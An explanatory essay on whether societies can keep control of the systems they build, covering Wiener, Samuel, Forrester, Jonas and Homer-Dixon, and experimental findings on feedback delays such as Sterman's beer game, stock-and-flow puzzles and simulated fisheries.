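# Can a technological species lose control of what it builds? Human cognitive limits, time horizons and large-scale systems

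## What does it mean for a species to outrun its own technology?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have argued that humans build systems they cannot then control, from automatic factories and computers to cities, shared rivers and the world economy. They have made this argument in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), system dynamics (the computer simulation of companies and societies), evolutionary biology, political science and moral philosophy. They seldom mean quite the same thing by it, but most of them compare how fast a technology acts or changes with how fast the people responsible for it can notice and correct problems.

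A technology has outrun a society when, over a stated period, the harm it causes accumulates faster than people correct it. Testing for this requires naming the harm, choosing a unit for it and fixing the dates, and the choice of dates can determine the answer. *Engineered by slow time, living in (too) fast time*, by the complexity scientist manlius, recounts how factories packed people into early industrial cities in unprecedented numbers, while sanitation, housing reform and public-health administration came later. A count of the sick that stopped before the sewers were built would show a society falling behind, even though continuing the count for some decades would show that it caught up. A society can also meet this definition without collapsing, and manlius expects recurrent crises and failing coordination more often than ruin.

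### Feedback, delay and accumulation

Feedback is information about the result of an action that returns to whoever acted and guides what they do next. A person in a shower, for example, feels the water and adjusts the tap. If the hot water takes ten seconds to arrive, an impatient person may keep turning the tap and get scalded. The time between an action and the moment when anyone can observe its result is called the feedback delay. It is ten seconds in this shower, but decades for the harm from smoking.

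The overseer is whoever tries to keep a system within bounds, such as the bather, a company or a government. Every overseer has a response lag, the time it takes to notice a problem, decide, act and have the action take effect. People often fail to distinguish the delay in noticing a problem from the delay in fixing it. A town may learn within a day that its water is bad but need four years to agree on a treatment plant and build it.

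A stock is an accumulated quantity, and flows are the rates that fill or drain it. If a bath gains ten litres a minute from the tap and loses four down the drain, turning the tap down to five feels like a large correction, but the water keeps rising. Uncorrected harm is also a stock. If new harm arises at a rate *h* and people repair it at a rate *c*, the stock changes by *h* − *c* per unit of time. A society can therefore repair more harm every year and still see the total grow, as long as *h* exceeds *c*.

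A slow response does more harm when the problem is growing. A quantity that takes time *D* to double (its doubling time) multiplies by 2^(*L*/*D*) during a response lag *L*. Suppose the duckweed on a garden pond doubles every three days, and the owner calls for help when it covers a quarter of the surface. If help takes six days to arrive, the weed will have doubled twice and covered the whole pond.

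A planning horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker takes consequences into account. One person can have several. For example, someone who lives from payday to payday may also be paying off a thirty-year mortgage.

In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" to describe how people decide with limited knowledge, attention and ability to calculate. He argued that they therefore search only until they find something good enough. Someone looking for a flat, for example, might see five or six before taking the first with enough light at a bearable rent. This is often sensible, but it does damage when people fail to consider something that turns out to matter, and delayed consequences are among the easiest things to leave out.

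### Four claims under one name

The worry that people cannot keep up with what they build contains four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others. *Lateness* is the claim that consequences arrive too late for anyone to learn from them. *Lifespan* is the claim that consequences arrive after the people who made the decisions have died or left office. *Speed* is the claim that a system acts before its overseer can respond. *Complexity* is the claim that a system has more possible states than its overseers can represent.

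Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made the classic argument that a machine's speed can put it beyond human control in a lecture of December 1959. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver has reacted to seeing it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the printed version of the lecture, Wiener (1960) allowed that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they make. But machines work faster than their makers, so the understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism can no longer change anything. Being able to switch a machine off doesn't help an overseer who doesn't know when to do it. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no report of where his limbs are. He concluded that people who start a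 machine they cannot interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

Wiener's main example was programs that learned to play checkers by adjusting the weight they gave to different features of a position. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known one, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer laid down, and that, "Wiener to the contrary", nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*).

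Samuel may well be right that machines have no will, but that doesn't affect Wiener's argument about speed, which assumes only that results can arrive before anyone has understood them.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had not softened nearly two decades later, when he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who blame the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981). In the same comments, he also credited the computer with a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain, which is Wiener's own premise. The absence of the feared harm by 1981 is fair evidence about the computers of those two decades and how people used them, but it does not settle what happens when people hand over more to computers.

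Lateness is a failure in which the overseer can act quickly enough but learns of the problem too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to run at maximum output. Its owner finds an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles and realizes that production should have stopped six months before. Earlier news of demand or a decent forecast would have prevented this, which faster reflexes could not have done.

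Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, thought that delayed effects could mislead decision-makers, which is worse than leaving them uninformed. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that a policy that improves matters for the first five to ten years usually makes them worse after that, and that policies with good long-run effects may do harm at first. Where this is true, a conscientious decision-maker who watches the results learns the wrong lesson and does more of whatever is causing the trouble. However, Forrester based this generalization on his experience with simulated companies and cities, and he gave no count of actual policies.

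Wiener noticed that the same difficulty arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is slower. He extended the point to the human lifespan, writing that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in the life of an individual. A scientist therefore sees only a small part of the process and has to imagine where the rest may lead. The philosopher Hans Jonas built an ethics on this gap in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that older moral rules assumed that an act affects people who are nearby and alive now, but technology had extended the effects of action well beyond what people can foresee, to people who cannot complain because they do not yet exist. Jonas concluded that the living have a duty to keep genuinely human life possible, and that when forecasts conflict on a matter of that size, the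 bad one deserves more weight.

Short human lifespans and delayed consequences are problems that need different solutions. An office that keeps records and outlives its staff can learn from a consequence that takes forty years to appear, but better records will not give anyone in the office a reason to care about the next forty years.

Forrester made a narrow, testable claim about complexity. He found that managers of troubled companies could accurately describe their policies, pressures and reasons, but misjudged how the parts behaved together. He would turn one person's assumptions into a computer model, revise it until that person agreed with every assumption, and then run it. The model usually did something the person had not expected, and in many companies the known policies were enough by themselves to produce the trouble. The claim applies bounded rationality to a single task, working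 out the consequences of what one already believes. Later researchers tested people on this task in the laboratory, using exercises such as the beer game, a simulated supply chain that Forrester's group at MIT had devised around 1960.

Forrester's large simulations are weaker evidence. He modelled world population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital that goes to farming, then simulated a 75 per cent cut in resource use from 1970. The simulated world avoided a resource shortage but ran into a pollution crisis, which reduced population to a sixth of its peak within twenty years. The run illustrates how relieving one constraint can push a system into the next, but the result follows from relationships that Forrester chose. In the run without the cut, population stopped rising by 2020, when the real population was still growing.

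Atreides (2023) makes a broad claim in *The Human Governance Problem*: "Humanity has already created systems too complex for humanity itself to manage." Atreides attributes this to limited "cognitive bandwidth", but most of the support is illustration, such as the 4,334-page United States tariff schedule and bills in Congress that often approach or exceed a thousand pages. Nobody needs to hold a whole tariff schedule in mind, though, because an importer can look up the relevant line.

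The Colorado River is a better case. Since a 1922 compact, south-western states have allotted 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, significantly more than its average flow. That is a serious failure, but comparing two numbers is within anyone's cognitive bandwidth, and hard bargaining among states or the late arrival of the shortage may explain it better than complexity does. Atreides also does not consistently distinguish between being unable to run large systems optimally and being unable to run them at all. As a remedy, Atreides proposes artificial general intelligence, defined as conscious, having free will and matching the average person across a wide variety of tasks.

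An overseer can control a system without representing all of its states. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without tracking the temperature at every point in it. But the overseer needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances that arise, a condition the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety.

### The evolutionary-mismatch argument

Forrester argued that people never evolved the skill to understand systems full of interacting feedback loops because, until very recently, nobody needed it. The psychologist Robert Ornstein and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made the same argument at book length in *New World New Mind* (1989).

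The Human Journey's *New World New Mind*, a summary from the institute that Ornstein founded, argues that the human mind evolved to notice sudden events and treat gradual change as a static background. On the savanna, little changed during a lifetime. Ancestors who reacted at once to the crack of a stick were more likely to survive than those who waited to see what it was, and nobody gained anything by tracking a change that took decades. Human brains have not changed significantly in at least 50,000 years, but people now live with warming of about 0.02°C a year, which no one can feel. Cigarettes killed more people in the week of 11 September 2001 than the attacks did, but few people noticed those deaths. The evolutionary biologist David Barash adds in Nautilus that an ancestor who struggled with a continent-scale problem would have gained nothing, and might well have left fewer descendants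 than a neighbour who saved the effort for an enemy with a club.

Whatever the origins of the human mind, people can learn skills their ancestors had no need for, such as reading. Advocates of mismatch supply some of the best material against a strong version of their own argument. In Nautilus, Barash imagines a baby from the Pleistocene savanna switched at birth with one from present-day America. He expects both to grow up functional, one perhaps hunting mastodons and the other perhaps flying jets. If they were switched as adults, both would fail. The biology is the same in each case, so the difference lies in what they were taught. The Human Journey makes the same concession about an infant adopted out of a tribal society. Barash also gives a real example. Primates that evolved in trees had no reason to control where they defecated, yet nearly every human child learns to use a toilet.

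The objection may not hold for new kinds of problems. The switched baby does well because its culture already has the skills and teaches them, but a new problem may need skills that no culture has yet. Ornstein and Ehrlich, in a passage on The Human Journey's site, complain that the normal pace of cultural evolution is now too slow, even though they consider humans the most adaptable creatures on the planet. This shifts the question from the age of the brain to the speed of teaching and institutions, which researchers can measure far more easily than they can reconstruct the brain's history.

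Some people who appear blind to a slow threat do perceive it. According to The Human Journey, Exxon executives knew by 1981 that climate change was a terrible risk and spent tens of millions of dollars spreading false information about it. Publishers Weekly's review of *New World/New Mind* called the book important and urgent "whether or not one accepts the biological premise", which seems about right. The premise suggests where to look for errors, but researchers need experiments to find out whether people make them.

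### Inevitable, likely or occasional

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon came closest to treating the problem as a race between two rates. In his 1995 journal article *The Ingenuity Gap*, he asked whether people can be "smart enough at the right times and places" to keep resource scarcity from hurting them. Ingenuity here means ideas for solving technical and social problems. Portland State University's notes on his 2000 book of the same title quote a definition of the gap as a shortfall between a rapidly rising need for ingenuity and an inadequate supply.

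Carnegie Endowment (2000), summarising an event, reports the argument that human creativity is nearly infinite but that societies fall short in creating, implementing and delivering solutions. In an interview with his publisher, Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*, Homer-Dixon says that people also raise their own need for solutions by wanting big cars and houses.

Thomas Homer-Dixon's most worrying mechanism is a feedback loop, described in a passage from his book that Backreaction's *The Ingenuity Gap* (2008) reproduces. A society that "loses the race between requirement and supply" of ingenuity grows poorer and more discontented, its government loses legitimacy, and violence drives out the money and skilled people that might have produced solutions. The theory's weakness is that nobody can measure ingenuity, and an analyst who infers a gap from a society's failure cannot then use the gap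 to explain that failure. Counting harm and repair directly avoids this circular reasoning.

Thomas Homer-Dixon's article refers to "some societies", while the book blurb on his website uses the phrase "as a species" and describes forces that are "neither managed nor manageable". These are different claims, and writers on this subject easily shift from one to the other. The strongest version is that any technological species must eventually lose control of what it builds. Human history can't settle this, because our failures don't show that every such species must fail, and the next technology could always be the fatal one, however many we have managed so far. Proving the claim would require an argument from something all such species share, like those offered for the Great Filter, a supposed barrier that keeps most life from ever spreading beyond its planet.

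A more moderate version of the claim is that societies have a persistent tendency to fall behind their technology, but institutions can offset it. If that is right, failures should be most common where delays are long, growth is fast and institutions are weak. Sceptics can reply that each failure has its own history and that they share no common root in delay or complexity.

Most of these writers held the moderate version, even if their most quotable sentences suggest otherwise. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that the danger of computers getting the upper hand was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness", a fault people can correct. Forrester feared that people would lose control of their own society unless they came to understand it and acted soon, and he expected computer models to help them do so. Ornstein and Ehrlich proposed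 a school curriculum. Samuel was closer to the sceptics, because he blamed human failings and saw no special danger in the machine.

The historical cases that manlius describes tend to support the same conclusion. Health in the industrial cities improved only after people reorganised their politics and institutions; economic growth alone was not enough. The correction for fossil fuels is still incomplete, because existing power stations and pipelines commit a society to future emissions even if its voters change their minds. False news travels farther and faster than true news on online platforms, and institutions are often slow to react. But an author illustrating a mismatch will naturally pick cases where one occurred. Measuring how strong the tendency is would also require counting the technologies that societies absorbed without much trouble.

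## How well do people steer systems that respond late?

Forrester based his claim that managers misjudge how the parts of a company behave together on troubled firms, where many other things could also have gone wrong. Testing the claim requires a task with a known good answer, so that an experimenter can see how far people fall short and why. In most of the tasks researchers have built, a player tries to keep a stock, such as beer in a warehouse or fish in the sea, near a target when corrections take time to work or news of the results comes late. The usual failure is overshoot, going past the target because corrections arrive late.

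### The beer game

The beer game is the best known of these tasks. Secondary-school pupils, chief executives and government officials have all played it, and researchers now give it to AI agents. John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, made the classic analysis of how people play it. In the version described in his *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), four people sit along a board as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and beer both take time to move along the chain, so every player except the factory waits at least four weeks for a delivery, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory brews its own beer and never runs short of capacity, so it always waits three weeks.

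Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost. Teammates may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want.

Each player starts with 12 cases in stock, and a steady four cases a week move through the chain. The only disturbance comes in week 5, when customer demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there until the game ends.

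Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players over four years and kept 11 games (44 players) after discarding those with serious bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the results, if anything, overstate how well people played. Even so, the average team's costs were $2,028, compared with $204 when a computer applied a simple ordering rule using no more information than the players had.

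The games went wrong in much the same way. Stocks ran down at the retailer first and then further up the chain, and players responded by ordering more. By about week 20 to 25, the average player owed 35 cases. Then the beer arrived, and stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases. The swings grew at every step away from the customer. Retailers' orders peaked at 15 cases a week on average, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32, four times what customers were buying. Supply-chain researchers call this growing variability the bullwhip effect.

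### Orders already on the way

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a simple rule to each one's orders:

*order* = *expected demand* + *α* × (*target* − *inventory* − *β* × *supply line*)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Inventory here means stock minus any beer the player owes. The supply line is the beer a player has ordered but not yet received. More generally, it is any correction someone has ordered that has not yet taken effect.

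Expected demand is the player's forecast of incoming orders. Each week it moves a fraction *θ* of the way from the old forecast towards the latest order. The target is the stock the player wants, plus an allowance for beer in transit. The number *α* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week. The number *β* is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account, ranging from 0 for a player who forgets each order until the beer arrives to 1 for a player who counts every case on order.

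Suppose a retailer is eight cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and the retailer tries to correct the whole shortage every week (an *α* of 1). The shortage will stay at eight until the first delivery arrives, so how much extra the retailer orders before then depends entirely on *β*.

| Share of supply line counted (*β*) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
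| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.34 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | about 19 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the middle row, for example, the second week's order is 8 − 0.34 × 8, or about 5.3. A retailer who ignores the supply line ends up with 24 cases too many, even though each week's order looked reasonable given the empty shelf.

On average, the players counted about a third of what they had on order (*β* = 0.34), and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds. They closed about a quarter of the gap each week (average *α* = 0.26), so the excess built up more slowly than in the table. In the computer's best run, both numbers were 1. It is therefore safe to react strongly if you count what is already on order, and reacting cautiously only partly makes up for forgetting it.

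The factory player on a team called Grizzly ignored beer already on order (*β* = 0) and tried to close about two-thirds of the gap in stock each week. Beer takes three weeks to brew, so this player ordered roughly twice what was needed before any of it arrived. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases. The factory player on a team called Suds faced a harder test, because the distributor's orders there rose to 50. But this player counted the whole supply line and cut orders before the backlog peaked, so the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

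The rule fits well for something so simple, accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in orders on average. The tenfold cost comparison is less solid, because Sterman found the computer's settings by trying many of them on this same pattern of demand. The computer didn't know future demand while it played, but its settings had been chosen to suit it. A human team could not have tuned itself like that, so the tenfold figure is probably too harsh on the teams, though it would be hard to explain Grizzly's 69 cases this way.

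After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. When they learned that demand had jumped from four cases to eight and stayed there, many were shocked and some refused to believe it. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. Many thought the remedy was to forecast customer demand better, the kind of wrong lesson Forrester had warned about. Sterman argues that even a perfect forecast would not be enough for someone who ignores the supply line.

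### Bathtubs, shops and the atmosphere

The beer game combines delays, rivals and a clock, so a player could fail for several reasons at once. Researchers therefore tried the simplest task they could think of, one stock with one inflow and one outflow, and no delay or feedback at all. Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how much water was in the tub over time. Fewer than half got it right, according to Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*

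Cronin and colleagues used a similar puzzle about a department store. A graph shows how many people enter and leave during each of 30 minutes, and the first two questions ask when the most people entered and when the most left. Of 173 graduate students in an MIT course, 96 per cent and 95 per cent answered these correctly, so they could evidently read the graph. The other two questions ask when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. It is fullest at minute 13, when the lines cross, because until then more people enter than leave. After that it loses more people than it had gained, so it is emptiest at the end. Working this out requires only seeing which of the two areas between the lines is larger. Although all the students had taken calculus, only 44 per cent found the fullest minute and 31 per cent the emptiest.

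Their mistakes followed a pattern. Some 29 per cent said that the shop was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals most exceeded departures, and 30 per cent said it was emptiest at minute 17, when departures most exceeded arrivals. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls with its flows. It works in ordinary cases where a cause and its effect rise together, and also when the net flow grows exponentially, because the stock then does too. It fails when the net flow stops rising and starts to fall. A government that halves its deficit is still adding to its debt, but someone using the heuristic would expect the debt to fall.

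The same mistake matters more for the climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the air until natural processes remove it, and in the 2000s people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as nature was removing them. The amount in the air would therefore have kept rising even if emissions had fallen by a quarter. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) asked people what would have to happen to emissions for the amount in the air to level off. According to Cronin and colleagues' summary, the great majority expected the amount to follow the same path as emissions, and so concluded that it could stabilise while emissions stayed above removals. In *Risk Communication on Climate*, Sterman (2008) reported poor understanding among MIT graduate students as well.

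Sterman and Booth Sweeney offer this as one reason Americans could call climate change a serious risk and still think deep cuts could wait. Someone who believes the air will clear as soon as emissions fall has little reason to act early. The experiments are stronger evidence of the error in reasoning than of its political effect. A voter who understands how carbon dioxide accumulates may still oppose a fuel tax, and Exxon's executives had been given an explanation of the process.

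A more technical objection is that the puzzles test skill with graphs. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format*, a paper for a system dynamics conference, points out that early versions all used graphs with coordinate axes, which may have hidden what people understood. Cronin and colleagues had anticipated part of this and tried fewer data points, other displays, more familiar settings and extra motivation, but the difficulty persisted. The high scores on the first two questions also show that the students could read off values. But someone who can read a value from a graph may still be unable to reason with the graph, so the share of people who fail probably depends partly on the format. People who fail the puzzle also won't necessarily let a real bath overflow, because they can watch the water.

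### Growth that starts small

People also have trouble with quantities that keep doubling. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of a rapidly growing series, labeled as a pollution index, and asked them to estimate later values. Most estimates were far too low.

The error grows the further ahead people have to look. Suppose an outbreak doubles every three days, starting with a rise from 100 cases to 200. Someone who expects another 100 cases every three days will predict 300 on day six, when the true number is 400, and may not notice much wrong. For day 30 they will predict 1,100, when the true number is 102,400. An overseer who reasons like this won't see the need to hurry until most of the available time has gone.

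In a 2020 study, the psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found the same error in the United States at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans tended to think of the number of infections as growing by a steady amount rather than multiplying. Prompting them to avoid the error improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing. This is better evidence than the climate studies provide that misunderstanding how a system changes can affect which policies people want, because the researchers changed people's understanding and then measured their support for a policy. But what people say in a survey during an emergency may not last, and real epidemics stop doubling when people stay at home or become immune.

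### Later news and stronger feedback

In the beer game, a player can see the state of the warehouse at once but has to wait for a correction to arrive. Often, information about the system arrives late instead. *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* (Brehmer, 1989) gives the example of industrial plants where the effects of an operator's action may not show for hours. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, studied this kind of delay with Robert Allard in a simulated forest fire. The player is a fire chief who sends units around a map to put out fires, which spread while the chief is deciding. In some versions the units' reports arrive late, so the chief sees an earlier state of the fire.

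Players did considerably worse when reports were late. They could have compensated by letting the crews act on what the crews could see, but they seldom did, and kept giving orders from out-of-date maps. They seem to have mistaken late reports for slow or disobedient crews. This situation is harder than the beer game, where players could add up the supply line from a sheet of paper. Players with late reports have to infer what has happened since the reports were sent, and can do so only if they know the reports are late.

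An experiment that varies only the delay can show whether delay itself causes the trouble. In *Effects of feedback complexity on dynamic decision making*, Sterman and Diehl (1993) varied both the length of the delay and the strength of the feedback from a player's decisions to later conditions in a one-person inventory task. Performance got worse as either increased. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, observe that giving players more information in these experiments did not eliminate their neglect of the supply line.

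In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) studied feedback strength in a more realistic setting, the launch of a new product. They began with Atari, whose video-game sales went from $35 million in 1976 to over $2 billion before the market filled up and the company lost $539 million in 1983. In their simulation, 122 students at MIT's management school each ran a company for ten simulated years, setting a price and a production capacity target every quarter. New capacity took a year to arrive on average. Happy customers told others about the product, so sales led to more sales until almost everyone who wanted one had one. Sales then fell to the level needed to replace worn-out units.

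Paich and Sterman ran five versions of a market game that differed only in the strength of word of mouth and how long the product lasted. Stronger word of mouth and longer-lasting products cause sales to peak higher and then fall further. They compared each player's result with what a player could have earned in the same version, so that they would not mistake a difficult market for bad management. Players still fell much further short of that benchmark when the feedback was strong. Practice raised average scores but did not remove this difference.

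Low prices and rapid expansion help to explain why. Both are sensible ways to win customers in a calm market, but in a market driven by word of mouth they speed up the boom, so buyers run out sooner and the company is left with factories it ordered a year earlier. The players had time to think, and they did not have to outguess a live opponent because the rival firm followed a simple fixed rule. They could also lose any amount of money without going bankrupt.

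### A fishery with one owner

People can overfish even when they have no competitors. The standard explanation for overfishing is the tragedy of the commons, in which nobody holds back because the other boats would catch whatever fish they left. The Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes removed this motive by giving each player sole ownership of a simulated fishery, so a player who left fish in the water would benefit later. The players, many of whom worked in Norwegian fisheries, still built too many boats and reduced the fish stock below the level that would have earned them the most.

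A fleet is easy to overbuild because large catches from a shrinking stock look just like large catches from a healthy one. By the time catches fall, the owner has boats that will last for years. Moxnes then tested a simpler problem, in which each player was again the sole owner, this time of a reindeer herd that ate slow-growing lichen. Players had good information about how much lichen there was and how fast it grew, but they tended to keep too many animals for too long. As with the bath, a small cut to the herd doesn't stop the decline if the reindeer still eat more lichen than grows back.

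These results are compatible with the tragedy of the commons, which can occur alongside misjudgement and make it worse. But they imply that competition is not the only cause of over-exploitation, so private ownership or a single responsible manager would not be enough to prevent it.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner instead made a task as complicated as possible. Players in his Lohhausen study acted as mayor of a small simulated town for ten simulated years, with wide powers over its factory, housing, taxes and much else. Some did well and others ruined the town. Dörner found that the better mayors asked more about why things happened and stayed with a problem until they had dealt with it, while the worse ones jumped between subjects or concentrated on something small that they could manage. Intelligence test scores were poor predictors of success. The town had so many connected variables,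 though, that it's hard to say which of its features caused the unsuccessful mayors to fail. The study is therefore more useful for describing how people behave when they are losing control than for measuring the effect of delay.

### Do the results apply outside the laboratory?

A sceptic could object that the beer game's rules make players do badly. Players can't talk to each other, only one of the four sees customer demand, and that demand changes without warning. In those conditions, ordering extra may be a sensible precaution. Players may also distrust their teammates, and a team that has fallen far behind has no reason to keep costs down when only the winner gets paid.

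Sterman had partly answered this with an earlier experiment in which each player alone made the investment decisions for a simulated economy. Players didn't know how demand would change, but they otherwise had complete information, no time limit and no teammates to distrust. They still produced large cycles, and a version of the same ordering rule accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in their decisions.

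Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed that uncertainty from the beer game. They told 44 business undergraduates that customers would order between zero and eight cases each week, with each number equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout. Players worked at separate computers, which prevented bookkeeping errors, and every team earned more by cutting its costs, even if it could not come first. With demand known and stable, a player whose stocks have reached the right level does best by passing on exactly the orders that come in, so there should be no bullwhip effect.

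Orders still became more variable in 82 per cent of the steps from one player to the next. Croson and Donohue also estimated that an extra case of beer in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 of a case on average, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Both figures would be 1 under the best policy. All 44 players gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. Sterman's players, who knew nothing about demand, had averaged 0.26 and 0.09, so knowing the demand seems not to have helped players take account of beer on order.

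In a second experiment, another 44 students could also see everyone's inventory in a chart updated each week. Forty-two of them still gave too little weight to orders they had placed but not yet received. The chart did reduce the variance of orders, by 51 per cent for distributors and 37 per cent for manufacturers, but by less than 9 per cent for retailers and wholesalers. Croson and Donohue suggest that players far from the customer used the chart to see demand coming and to avoid overreacting to it. Better information can therefore help an overseer who gets no better at remembering past corrections.

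Relying on students weakens these studies only somewhat, because other groups make similar errors. Sterman's sample included executives on short courses and senior managers of a computer company. Croson and Donohue repeated their first experiment with 20 members of a logistics managers' association, and dropped one team because two of its members had colluded. Of the remaining 16 people, 15 underweighted the supply line. They still did better than the students, with the variance of orders growing by 14 to 55 per cent at each step, compared with 48 to 111 per cent for students. These professionals were unpaid, however, and many already knew the game, so familiarity with it, rather than work experience, may explain their better results. For stock and flow puzzles, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015), in *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?*, found the usual errors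 among 400 people tested online.

The laboratory results are harder to apply to actual companies, where a warehouse computer lists every outstanding order and can place the next one itself. Sterman accepts that "it is not credible that individual managers forget that they have goods on order." The pattern of his game does appear in the economy. In American industry between 1947 and 1987, he found that output of materials swung further around its trend than output of consumer goods (a standard deviation of 10 per cent against about 6) and lagged behind it by a few months. But firms can also produce a bullwhip effect without forgetting their outstanding orders, by ordering in large batches, stocking up during price cuts or exaggerating their needs in a shortage.

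In real markets, Sterman explains, the supply line is spread among competitors. When offices are scarce and rents are high, each developer starts a building that will take years to finish. Developers know what they have under construction but not what everyone else has, so together they may correct the same shortage several times over. He notes that such markets, including commercial construction, machine tools and farm commodities, are among the least stable. Teaching developers to count their own supply lines would do little to prevent a glut of offices, but a public register of planned buildings might.

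## Can people learn from consequences that arrive late?

Most people who play the beer game in experiments play it once, so their poor results might be due to inexperience. Someone who ran the same warehouse for years might learn that the beer they ordered always arrives eventually, but only if they could tell which of their earlier actions produced the results they now see. Researchers call working this out the credit-assignment problem. It is trivial when a light comes on as you press the switch. When a result takes three months to appear, any decision made in those months could be responsible, and so could events that nobody decided.

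### Why neglect looks like success

Suppose a factory has 100 workers. Eighty make ten units each a week, and 20 maintain and improve the machines, so the factory makes 800 units a week. The manager moves ten people from maintenance to production, and output rises to 900 the following week. Three months later the neglected machines start to break down, each production worker makes only eight units a week, and output falls to 720. By then the manager has also changed a supplier, altered the shifts and hired a new foreman, any of which might have caused the drop.

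If the manager now moves the last ten maintenance workers to production, output returns to 800 at once, and the policy that caused the trouble seems to have fixed it. If he moves ten people back to maintenance instead, output drops to 640 and stays there until the machines recover three months later. A manager who judges each change by the next few weeks will therefore prefer the harmful one every time.

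*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, describes fieldwork at a manufacturing company. Managers who pressed people to work harder got more output straight away, but the lost maintenance caused problems later. Over time, the managers came to believe that their workers were lazy and needed constant supervision, and that improvement programmes could not work in their company. They held these beliefs firmly even where they were false.

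To find out whether delay alone could cause this, Rahmandad and colleagues built a simulated manager who divides a fixed number of working hours among production, maintenance and process improvement. Output at time *t* is

*output*(*t*) = *A*₁(*t* − *T*₁)^*a* × *A*₂(*t* − *T*₂)^*b* × *A*₃(*t* − *T*₃)^*c*

where each *A* is the time given to one activity, each *T* is how long that activity takes to affect output, and the exponents add up to 1. This is a deliberately easy problem. It has one best division of hours, which never changes, and output falls away smoothly on every side of it. The manager knows that delays exist and tries to allow for them, but has to estimate their length. If improvement work takes 20 weeks to pay off and the manager believes it takes eight, he will credit today's output to the wrong weeks.

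In *Effects of feedback delay on learning* (2009), Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman gave the manager four ways of learning, from simply repeating whatever had worked well to running regressions with the correct equation. All four reliably found the best division when delays were absent or short, and also when the manager judged their length correctly. When he misjudged it, learning slowed greatly, and in many cases he never found the best division. He might wander from one policy to another or settle on a poor one, and he could come to believe it was the best available. This happened with the sophisticated methods as well as the simple ones, so more skill at analysing results does little to make up for not knowing when to expect them.

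### The number of histories to tell apart

Learning from delayed consequences takes many trials, even for a learner who knows how long the delay is. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations that track exactly as much of their past as the delay requires. In each period an organisation picks one of three actions, and its payoff depends on both its current and recent actions. If the effects reach back *K* periods, there are 3^*K* recent histories, and the organisation has to learn what each action is worth after each of them. With a delay of four periods, that makes 243 combinations of history and action to try, most of them more than once.

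The time organisations took to settle on a strategy closely followed the curve

*settling time* ≈ 10.8 × 2.6^*K*

which gives about 28 periods for a delay of one and about 3,500 for a delay of six. Each extra period of delay multiplied the time by about 2.6.

An organisation may also settle on a strategy that isn't the best one. In the main version of the simulation, the best strategy was to prepare for *K* periods, earning nothing, and then collect a payoff of 1. An organisation partway through has not yet earned anything from its effort, so it tends to undervalue the steps it has taken and give up. Rahmandad examined ten randomly chosen organisations with a delay of four periods. After 40,000 periods, one had found the best strategy, and the others were repeating various routines that seemed justified by their own experience.

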